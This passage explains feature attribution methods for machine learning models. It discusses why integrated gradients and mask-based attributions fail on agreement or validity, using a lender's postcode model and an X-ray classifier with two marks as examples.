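Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods, including IG, fail on agreement because gradients measure the response to tiny changes, while people usually care about larger ones. This criticism applies more to plain gradients than to IG, which adds up slopes over a long distance, but IG can fail on agreement too. For min(*c*, *s*) with a zero baseline, its prediction that setting *s* to 0 will change nothing is wrong by 1. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods that replace tokens with zeros or random words fail on validity instead, because the model has never learned to respond to such replacements.

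Their own language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat a mask as a missing word. They define a token's attribution as the change in the output when a mask replaces that token. For a single token, the attribution therefore automatically agrees with the direct test of masking it, but training still has to ensure validity.

A lender could similarly blank the postcode in some of its training records. Blanking a new applicant's postcode would then fairly test what the model does without it. The lender should also swap in other real postcodes, because a model can learn to handle blanks well and still treat rich and poor areas differently. If the lender imposed the constraint by training on copies of records with altered postcodes, repeating those swaps is not an independent test, and the lender should use new applicants and postcodes that the training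 data did not include.

The choice of interventions matters as much as the tolerance. For the X-ray with two marks, IG's attributions of 0.5 each correctly predict the effect of removing both, but overstate the effect of removing either one by 0.5. Attributions based on single swaps are zero for each mark, so they predict the single removals exactly but understate the effect of removing both by 1. No pair of attributions can predict all three results, because the single removals require both to be zero and the joint removal requires them to sum to 1. A hospital that wants its classifier to ignore the marks should therefore list the removals that matter to it, including the joint one, and test each of them on the classifier.
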